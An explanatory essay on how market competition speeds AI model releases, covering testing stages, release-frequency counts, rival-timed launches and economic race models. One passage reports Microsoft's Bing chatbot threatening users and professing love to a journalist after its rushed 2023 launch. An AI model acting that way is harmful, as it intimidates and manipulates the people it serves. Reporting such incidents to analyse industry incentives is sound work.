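# How Market Competition Shortens the Time to Release AI Products

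## From trained model to released product

AI companies sell access to large models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of data to write text and code or carry out tasks on a computer. Several companies offer models of roughly similar ability, and each replaces its own within months. A product's time to market runs from the decision to build it to the day customers can use it. Competition pushes companies to shorten this time in most industries, but AI is unusual because developers do not fully know what a new model can do until they have made it. They therefore spend part of the time before release finding out, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to cut that part. Critics of the present pace fear a race to the bottom, in which each company takes less care because its competitors do, leaving all worse off. Some of them propose pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability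 gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

As of December 2026, the best-known competitors are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini, built by its Google DeepMind laboratory). Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and the maker of Grok, compete for the same users. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI compete largely through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Universities mostly don't sell products, but they compete for researchers and for the credit of publishing first, and companies build on what they publish. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, in months or in capability. How much a developer earns from its lead depends partly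 on switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or convenience by moving to another supplier.

### The stages of a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on September 3, 2026. The work behind it falls into stages that most developers share, though the stages have become less distinct.

Pretraining comes first. Engineers run text, code and other data through the model, which predicts what comes next at each step. Software then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) to improve later predictions. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Research managers usually decide beforehand how much data and computing to use, and pretraining ends when the run has used that amount. A company cannot postpone pretraining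 until after release, but it can shorten the stage by buying more chips or skip it by building on a model it has already pretrained.

Post-training turns this predictor into something a customer would pay for. Staff show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader, human or automatic, rewards the better attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the company's models' ability to reason at length before answering. OpenAI also built its rules for users under 18 into this stage. Axios reported that other models took a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Another round of post-training nearly always improves something, so managers have to decide when to stop, and they can leave unfinished work for the next version. That makes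 post-training easier to shorten than pretraining.

Outsiders can get some idea of how fast this process moves from a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, gives Astra's cutoff as April 30, 2026. OpenAI released the model eighteen weeks later, so it had to finish training and test the finished model within that time.

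Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before customers get it. Much of it uses fixed sets of questions and tasks. Another part is red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the new model misbehave. OpenAI put one measured portion of Astra's automated red-teaming at about 200,000 chip-hours, counted in an older type of chip. A thousand of those chips would finish that work in just over eight days, so a company can shorten this kind of testing by paying for more chips. Tests that need human experts or laboratory work are harder to speed up. OpenAI classed Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and wrote on release day that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

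Developers can also have models tested during training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined pre-release checkpoints of Astra, which are saved copies of a model still in development. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. Early testing may also miss abilities that a model gains later in training.

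Companies sometimes skip tests altogether. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family as Astra, with the safeguards it had built for the previous generation. It did not run its most demanding biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below an older model on all the easier ones. That seems reasonable, provided the easier tests measure the right thing.

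SecureBio is a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models, usually with access the developer grants voluntarily. The security company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra, though the institute had limited time. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

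A developer's published safety framework sets out what the tests must establish, and which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR, a third-party evaluator, found that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and companies revise them often. For example, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February 24 and July 8 of that year. Lawmakers have drawn on the frameworks for rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

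A developer reports its test results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its training, tests and safeguards. The card covers a single point in time. Tom's Guide quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch".

At OpenAI, the executives who decide whether a model has been tested enough to release are also responsible for the company's sales. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, first reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then judges the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the leadership approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

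Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work before or without public release, and it usually overlaps with testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model acts as its developers and users intend, before employees could use it. After a period of restricted use, OpenAI offered Astra widely inside the company as a coding agent. Staff paused any work that did not yet meet the new safeguards. The company generally decides alone when this stage begins and how long it lasts.

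A company benefits in two ways from using a model internally before releasing it. Employees find faults before customers do, and OpenAI based the monitoring it launched with Astra on the system it had been running in-house. The company can also use the model to help build its successor, but this practice has become disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days.

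The next step is staged access, which means giving a model to selected users first and to others later or never. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days". Google moved more slowly with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. It kept the model from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

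Developers stagger access to a model's abilities as well as its release dates. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a software flaw can be used in an attack. With the settings OpenAI reserves for vetted security workers, it completed 92%.

The US government has also become involved in this stage. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

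In a general release, a company makes the model available to everyone, or to everyone who will pay. Anthropic's launch of June 9, 2026 is a good example of how a company can reach this stage sooner. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, because the model was skilled at hacking. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, and to the selected group as Claude Mythos 5. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect dangerous requests and route them to an older, weaker model.

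Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even with overly broad safeguards, and that it would narrow them after launch. Until then, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, including harmless ones from biologists. More precise safeguards would have taken longer to build and delayed the release.

The sequence ends with updates after release, which can also start it again. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI clarified what its alignment tests could and could not establish. On September 22 it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. A week later it added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. In 26 days, the company had launched its top model, two cheaper models and a new kind of product.

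### Time to market and release cycle

A run of launches like that does not prove that anyone built a model faster. Time to market runs from the decision to build a single product to its release. The release cycle is the interval between one release and the next, and its length depends on whether one counts the releases of a product line, a company or the whole industry. Outsiders can work out release cycles from launch dates, but they can seldom measure time to market, because companies rarely publish when they decided to build a product and staged access makes the end date debatable.

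A hypothetical company needs twelve months for each model: two for planning and data, four for pretraining, three for post-training, and three for testing and staged access. If it finishes each model before starting the next, it releases one a year. The table shows its schedule, in months since the first project began, if it instead starts a new project every four months.

| Project | Start | Pretraining | Post-training | Testing and staged access | General release |
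|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2–6 | 6–9 | 9–12 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 6–10 | 10–13 | 13–16 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 10–14 | 14–17 | 17–20 | 20 |

Customers now see a new model every four months, although each one still takes twelve months to reach the market. When projects are evenly spaced, the release cycle equals the time to market divided by the number of projects under way, which here is 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months. The company needs more staff but not a second set of chips, because each pretraining run begins when the previous one ends. If five such companies spread their launches evenly, the industry's release cycle is about 24 days.

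Frequent releases can still leave testers too little time, even if no single project speeds up. On this schedule, the testers have one free month between models. If the company instead starts a project every two months, a new model reaches them while they still have a month's work left on the last one. The company must then hire a second team, test less, or let some tests run past the release date.

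Besides overlapping development work, a company can release more often by making several products from one pretraining run, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each additional product costs less than a wholly new model because it doesn't need its own pretraining run, but both count as one release in a tally of launches.

### Routes to customers

A finished model reaches its users by several routes, often within days of one another. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT offer it in a chat window, free or for a monthly fee. Employers can buy subscriptions to much the same service, often priced per user. Software developers connect their own programs to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) notes that Astra and Fable 5 both cost $10 per million tokens sent to the model and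 $50 per million tokens it returns. Cloud companies also resell access, and OpenAI announced Astra for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

A company may open some release routes before others, and safety is not always the reason. Anthropic gave API customers full access to Fable 5 immediately, but it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity.

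On all these routes, the model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partner, so the developer can change it or switch it off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of the June launch, after the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using them. According to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), the company cut off all users because it could not reliably block only foreign nationals. It has since restored both models.

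When a developer switches off a hosted model, businesses that built on it lose a working part of their own products. The developer also cannot recall text the model has already written, including any that a rival collected for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy part of its ability cheaply). Anthropic set one of Fable 5's classifiers to catch distillation attempts.

When a developer releases a model as downloadable weights, it publishes the file of parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without asking. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete existing copies, stop people from training the refusals out of them, or make anyone install a fix. It therefore has to finish every test that could change its decision to publish the weights before it releases them. A company that hosts its model can leave some testing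 until after launch and correct what it finds, at some risk to customers in the meantime.

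## How often new models come out, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days on average in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. A chart with these figures drew nearly a million views on X on September 22, 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 wrote it up in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The outlet counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days. It also counted at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers. Including these models shortens the average wait to just over six days. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted the chart and predicted a new model every day by early 2027.

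新智元 doesn't define a flagship model, and the average time between releases depends heavily on which models count. The 73-day figure probably comes from dividing 365 days by five models. systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* lists three main Claude models for 2023 (Claude, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1), and OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo that year. Including Claude 1.3, released in April 2023, would cut the average to 61 days.

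### A recount

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) are dated notes for software developers, so model releases in 2025 and 2026 can be counted in the same way.

Under a narrow rule, a launch is the first time a company offers a new general-purpose text model to its API customers generally. Models that one company launches on the same day count as one launch. The rule excludes small models launched on their own, "pro" versions that use more computing, models tuned for one use (such as coding, biology or ChatGPT's own chat window), models for invited users only, and updates that keep an old name. For example, it excludes GPT-5.3 because OpenAI offered developers only a coding version and a chat version.

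A broad rule counts every date on which either company first listed a text model under a new name, even if the model was small, specialised or restricted. Neither rule counts models for images, voice or video.

| Rule | 2025 | January 1 to September 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 11 launches, one every 33 days | 14 launches, one every 19 days |
| Broad | 22 launches, one every 17 days | 21 launches, one every 13 days |

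The narrow rule happens to give the same total as the press count, but it includes nine launches from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. The press count has eight for Anthropic. One way to reach that number is to add the invitation-only Claude Mythos Preview and leave out two Sonnet models that anyone could buy.

The average interval between releases fell by 43% under the narrow rule but by only 24% under the broad one. Anthropic accounts for most of the increase in releases under the narrow rule, because it went from five launches in 2025 to nine in under nine months. OpenAI's interval under the broad rule hardly changed, going from 23 days to 24. In 2025 OpenAI had released a series of side models that the narrow rule excludes, including o1-pro, o3-pro and several versions of its Codex coding model.

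Another problem is that staged access can give a model two launch dates. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on June 26, and general release followed on July 9. Using the general release date instead of the preview date moves the launch from the first half of the year to the second.

### Product lines, version steps and names

Anthropic sells several lines of models at once. In a public summary, Anthropic (2026) describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 as a small model for high-volume work. Fable, the newest line, sits above Opus. Counting releases separately for each line gives a different result from the pooled count.

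| Line | Launch dates | Days between launches |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Nov 24, 2025; Feb 5, Apr 16, May 28, Jul 24 and Sep 22, 2026 | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Sonnet | Sep 29, 2025; Feb 17, Jun 30 and Sep 28, 2026 | 141, 133, 90 |
| Fable | Jun 9, Sep 1 and Nov 9, 2026 | 84, 69 |
| Haiku | Oct 15, 2025; Oct 7, 2026 | 357 |

Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 launched on May 28, July 24 and September 22, at intervals of 57 and 60 days. 新智元 cites these launches as a sign that Anthropic had visibly sped up, though the gap between Opus releases grew slightly. Releases from OpenAI and Anthropic combined did become more frequent. By the narrow rule, the two companies launched a model every 25 days on average from January 1 to May 28, and every 15 days from then until September 22, partly because Anthropic had added Fable. Opus releases also became more frequent over a longer period, since the gap before Opus 4.5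 in November 2025 had been 111 days.

Even a single model line is an imperfect measure of how often new models come out, because its place in the range can change. Opus was Anthropic's top generally available line until Fable 5 came out. Its future was then uncertain, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, until Anthropic brought it back with Opus 5 as a cheaper model for everyday work.

OpenAI raised its count differently, by releasing the tiers of one generation on separate dates. In the naming system it adopted with GPT-5.6, the number marks the generation and Sol, Terra and Luna mark lasting tiers of ability, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. In July, OpenAI released all three tiers of GPT-5.6 to the public on the same day, which counts as one launch. In the autumn it spread the next generation over several dates: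 GPT-6 Astra on September 3, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26.

That is too short to build a new model from scratch. A small increase in the version number usually means that a company has done further work on an existing model, which it can do often. Google has instead given each step a new name. Between late September and late November it released Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and users joked that it was trying to complete the periodic table, according to 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*.

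Counting only large improvements would avoid much of this trouble. The investor Tunguz measured how much each new top model raised the highest score on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Jumps of three to five points came about once a quarter, with smaller steps in between. By that measure, clearly better models come out about every three months, which is much less often than every 18 days.

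### Launches timed against rivals

Competition can lead companies to launch more often just to stay in the news. It can also change the date of a particular launch, and this effect is better documented.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. It drew a very large audience within weeks, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" that December. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release it to the public. On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

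Both companies' rushed launches went badly. Google's advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bard didn't open to the public until March 21. Microsoft gave early users access to Bing's chatbot immediately, and in long conversations the chatbot threatened some of them and professed love to a journalist. Within two weeks Microsoft had limited users to five questions per conversation.

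These were responses to rivals. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, openly talked of making Google "dance", and ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared Google announced a product that it could not yet offer. Google had built LaMDA before ChatGPT's release, so the pressure shortened only the last part of the process, between having a working model and letting people use it. A rival's launch can rarely do more than that at short notice, because a company cannot train a frontier model in a week. It can bring forward a model that is nearly ready, cut a price, open a preview or make an announcement.

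Three years later, OpenAI was also worried about a competitor. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and S&P Global (2026) credited it with setting off a rapid series of launches, first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. Between those two launches, at the start of December, news organisations reported a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared his own "code red". He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising.

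GPT-5.2 followed on December 11, only 28 days after GPT-5.1. By comparison, GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 came 84 days after GPT-5.2. The short gap is consistent with OpenAI bringing the launch forward. However, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week. The memo is good evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that it changed the launch date. It is not evidence about Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six days after Gemini 3 and must have finished training before Gemini 3 came out.

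The first week of September 2026 was even more crowded. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1. OpenAI announced the same day that Astra was coming soon, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). On Wednesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Meta's model overtook Google's on the Artificial Analysis index within hours, according to 钛媒体's *模型发布当天就过时*. OpenAI released Astra on Thursday.

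The people CNBC interviewed disagreed about why the releases fell in the same week, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Altman said that all the companies were speeding up, and partly attributed the timing to everyone's return from summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, thought the timing was no coincidence. Noah Faro of Farsight, a start-up that makes AI tools for finance, said companies might learn of each other's plans through gossip, which spreads quickly, and by watching how much computing is available from the few suppliers they all rent from.

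Some arithmetic partly supports Abbasi. By the narrow rule, Anthropic had averaged about one launch every four weeks that year, and OpenAI one every seven or eight. Meta had released four Muse Spark models in about 22 weeks, and Google three Flash models in six weeks. If all four had picked their dates independently, they would have launched in the same week roughly once in seven years. But many other combinations of companies would have looked just as striking, and a shared cause, such as the end of the holidays, can bunch launches together even if no company is responding to another. The cluster is suggestive, but none of the four companies has said that it moved its date because of another, and no leaked plan shows it.

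In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on the same day that Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Government permission was a shared cause of the timing. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

Commentators also saw a motive in the timing when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. 钛媒体 presented the launch as an attack on Anthropic's prices while investors were judging the company. OpenAI may well have welcomed the timing, but 钛媒体 also reported that it had planned to release the model in October as GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped because of safety and alignment problems, and spent another month on training.

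### AI doing the development work

A different explanation for the faster pace is that companies now use AI to build AI. If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and check the results, a company can finish more models with the same staff, and would do so even without a rival.

新智元 prefers this explanation and cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic estimated that Claude could lead under 1% of AI research and development on its own in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. OpenAI estimated that by mid-August its AI agents were putting in 3.1 times as many eight-hour working days as its human researchers.

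Both figures measure effort, and a large rise in effort may not produce an equal rise in finished models. An agent may spend much of its time on experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. A shortage of something else, such as chips for pretraining or time for tests that need human experts, may also limit how many models are finished.

Anthropic's launch dates are a rough check on whether Claude's help with research speeds up releases. By the narrow rule, the company released a model every 30 days in the first half of 2026, and every 26 days from July 1 to November 9. That change is small, given that Claude's share of the research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in that period. The help may take longer to affect launch dates, since work on a model released in September began months earlier. Anthropic may also have used the help to improve each model instead of releasing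 more of them. Its own safety tests in September found that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for AI research ability, which concerns AI that could replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

### Telling the two causes apart

Launch dates alone are not enough to separate the effects of competition and technical ability on the pace of releases, because both would make releases more frequent. Internal schedules would be far more informative, but companies rarely publish them. If AI assistance is the main cause, companies should take less time to get from the start of a project to a finished model, even for models they keep for their own use. If competition is the main cause, most of the time saved should come between the finished model and its launch, when the company tests the model and decides who can have access.

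Planned launch dates would also help, if outsiders could see whether companies changed them after a rival's announcement. A researcher could compare the number of changes in the weeks after such announcements with the number in ordinary weeks, excluding changes caused by a government or a failed safety test.

The size of each improvement is easier to observe. Suppose a company used to release a model every six months that scored 12 points higher on a fixed test, and now releases one every two months that scores four points higher. It still gains two points a month, but releases the same work in smaller pieces. Competition for attention could produce that pattern by itself. If each new release gained six points instead, progress would have risen to three points a month, and better tools or more computing power would have to be part of the reason.

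Comparing products that one company builds with the same AI tools would also help. Anthropic took 357 days to replace Haiku 4.5 and 60 to replace Opus 5. Claude was available to help with both, so the difference must come largely from where Anthropic chose to assign its people and chips. That choice could reflect rivals' launches, customers' demand or the technical difficulty of building a good small model.

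The two causes may also reinforce each other. If AI tools save a company a month of engineering, it could use that month for longer testing, but a company that fears losing customers to a rival is more likely to launch a month sooner.

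## Why being first pays and caution costs

Long before companies sold AI, economists studied patent races, in which companies compete to finish an invention first. Only the winner gets the patent, so each company weighs the cost of working faster against a better chance of winning.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that several identical companies each pay for their research once, at the start. A company that pays more is more likely to finish in any month, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each company spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner because more companies are working on it. For example, if two companies each have a 5% chance of finishing in any month, the first success takes about ten months on average. With four companies that have each cut back to a 3% chance, it takes between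 eight and nine. Loury also found that each company spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its own progress reduces the others' chances.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed instead that a company pays for research month by month and stops as soon as anyone wins. Each company then spends more when it has more rivals, partly because a shorter race means fewer months to pay for. An AI company has both kinds of cost, since it commits money to data centres well in advance but pays salaries and chip rental by the month. Under either assumption, the first success comes sooner when there are more rivals.

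AI companies rarely compete for a patent, however, and a company that launches second can still sell its product. The gain from launching sooner depends on the advantages of reaching the market first.

### What the first company gains

Work on first-mover advantage usually starts from a 1988 article by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, drew on it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A first mover that keeps its methods secret can go on selling a better product than its rivals. Its customers get used to its product and face switching costs. It can also secure hardware, data and skilled researchers before these become scarce.

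*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how these advantages work in AI. Users supply prompts and corrections that the developer can use to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. An AI agent that has learned a person's habits is also harder to replace than a chatbot. A developer with the best model can also use it to build the next one faster. This last advantage doesn't require a public launch, so it is a reason to build quickly but not necessarily to release quickly.

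Followers have advantages too. They can copy the leader's research, see what customers want, wait until the rules are clearer and avoid investing in the wrong equipment. ChatGPT's success in 2022 showed other developers, at no cost to them, that the public wanted a chatbot. Askell and colleagues cite research arguing that such advantages often outweigh those of going first. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

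A follower is most likely to do better when it can copy the leader cheaply and customers can switch easily. Even then, a developer may want to be quick, because AI development may be what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead instead of to reach a particular invention. A company that is first by a month sells the best model for that month, and then has to compete for the lead again.

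### The price of one more week of testing

A company with a finished model has to decide whether to test it for another week. If it cares only about profit, it should delay the launch as long as

share paid × harm avoided > profit lost

The harm avoided is how much another week of testing lowers the chance of a serious failure, multiplied by the damage that failure would do to everyone. The share paid is the fraction of that damage the company would pay for through compensation, fines and lost customers. The profit lost is what the company gives up by launching a week later.

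The numbers in this example are invented. A company's new model might cause a failure that costs the world $40 billion. The first week of testing lowers the chance of this failure by one percentage point, which avoids $400 million of expected harm. Each further week avoids half as much as the week before, because testers find the most obvious faults first. If the company has no rivals, each week of delay costs it only $4 million, since most customers wait. Each rival with a similar product ready adds $8 million to that weekly cost, because some customers sign up with the rival and stay there.

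With three rivals, a week's delay costs the company $28 million. If it pays for 10% of any harm, the first week of testing is worth $40 million to it and the second is worth $20 million, so it launches after one week. The table shows how many weeks it tests in other cases.

| Rivals | Profit lost per week | Company pays 10% of harm | Company pays 50% | Company pays 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 million | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 weeks |
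| 1 | $12 million | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 3 | $28 million | 1 week | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 | $44 million | none | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |

Competition reduces testing most where liability is weak. If a company pays for a tenth of the harm its product causes, it stops testing altogether when the number of rivals rises from one to five. If it pays for half or more, it tests for two weeks less after the same rise.

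The share is likely to be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on people who never bought the product. One example is a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image made with AI.

The share is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses economists' values for a human life to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, that comes to $34 trillion. No court could collect that much from an AI company, and courts might not survive the worst disasters. Full legal liability would therefore do little to reduce the largest risks.

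Setting the share to 100% in the same formula is not enough to find the best release date for society. Part of the profit a company loses by waiting goes to its rivals, so society as a whole doesn't lose it. Customers also lose something when a useful product arrives late, and that loss does not appear in the company's accounts. Choi and colleagues find that a company without rivals chooses the best date for society if the ratio of the harm to others to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its profit. A company that pays for 10% of the harm leaves others with nine dollars of harm for every dollar it pays, so it would choose that date only if customers gained nine dollars for every dollar of its profit.

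The formula also needs an estimate of the chance of failure, which is hard to make before testing is finished. If several companies have similar models and make honest but different estimates, the most optimistic company will tend to launch first. The others then face the higher cost of delay.

### A model of teams that also fear disaster

In the best-known model of an AI race, teams cut their precautions even though they bear full liability for a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, assumes that if a disaster happens, every team loses everything it could have won.

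In the model, each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

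Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities, and that one is ahead by a lead d (the paper writes Δ). The leader chooses safety level s, and the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by setting its own safety level just below s − d. This option is worth almost s − d, because the follower's AI works with about that probability and is then worth 1.

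The follower overtakes if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e, where s is the leader's safety level, d is its lead and e is the enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity, which is the result in the paper.

The lead is measured in units of safety, not months, so a follower who is 0.3 behind must give up 0.3 more safety than the leader to draw level. When enmity (e) is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90%. When enmity is 0.5, the same leads give chances of 40% and 80%.

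In practice nobody can choose the size of the lead, so Armstrong and colleagues averaged over many possible leads. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill counts for more than risk-taking. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

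| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row shows teams that know nothing. They all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, again capped at 1. Two teams choose 2 ÷ 2 = 1, and five choose 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose from a risky design and more to gain from overtaking the rest.

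In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Information about rivals also increases the danger, because a leader will cut its precautions if it knows a rival is close behind.

These results depend on several assumptions. There is one race with one winner, and the losers sell nothing. Each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. Each increase in safety reduces progress by the same proportion, although in practice some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions, also improves the product. Customers cannot refuse to buy. The model therefore fits a race to a single, decisive AI much better than competition to sell chatbot subscriptions, where a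 company that comes second this month may come first the next.

### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Askell and colleagues applied the argument to ordinary companies. They treated careful development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

In a hypothetical market, two companies each earn 10 if both test thoroughly and 4 if both cut testing. If only one cuts testing, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each company earns more by cutting testing, whatever the other does, so both cut it and earn 4 instead of 10.

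Now suppose that customers or regulators punish a company that is less careful than its rival, so that it earns 9 instead of 12. Testing thoroughly becomes the better choice if the company thinks the chance p that its rival will also test is above two thirds, because 10p + 2(1 − p) is then greater than 9p + 4(1 − p).

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate by taking care: they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone takes care, lose little if only they take care, gain little from cutting corners while others take care, and lose a lot if everyone cuts corners. Trust can also build more trust, since a company that visibly keeps its promises gives its rival a reason to do the same. Cooperation is harder when competitors are close, because a small advantage can change who is ahead.

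On this reasoning, drug makers should also cut corners, since they gain a lot from reaching the market early. They generally don't, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that these companies already bear more of the harm their products cause. Regulators, courts, customers and the industry's own rules together set a minimum level of safety that companies must meet as they race to market. Drug approval is the best-known of these requirements. In the delay formula, the share of harm the company bears is higher, and a rival cannot gain by launching an untested drug because the law forbids it. Askell and colleagues concede that something else about the industry might be responsible.

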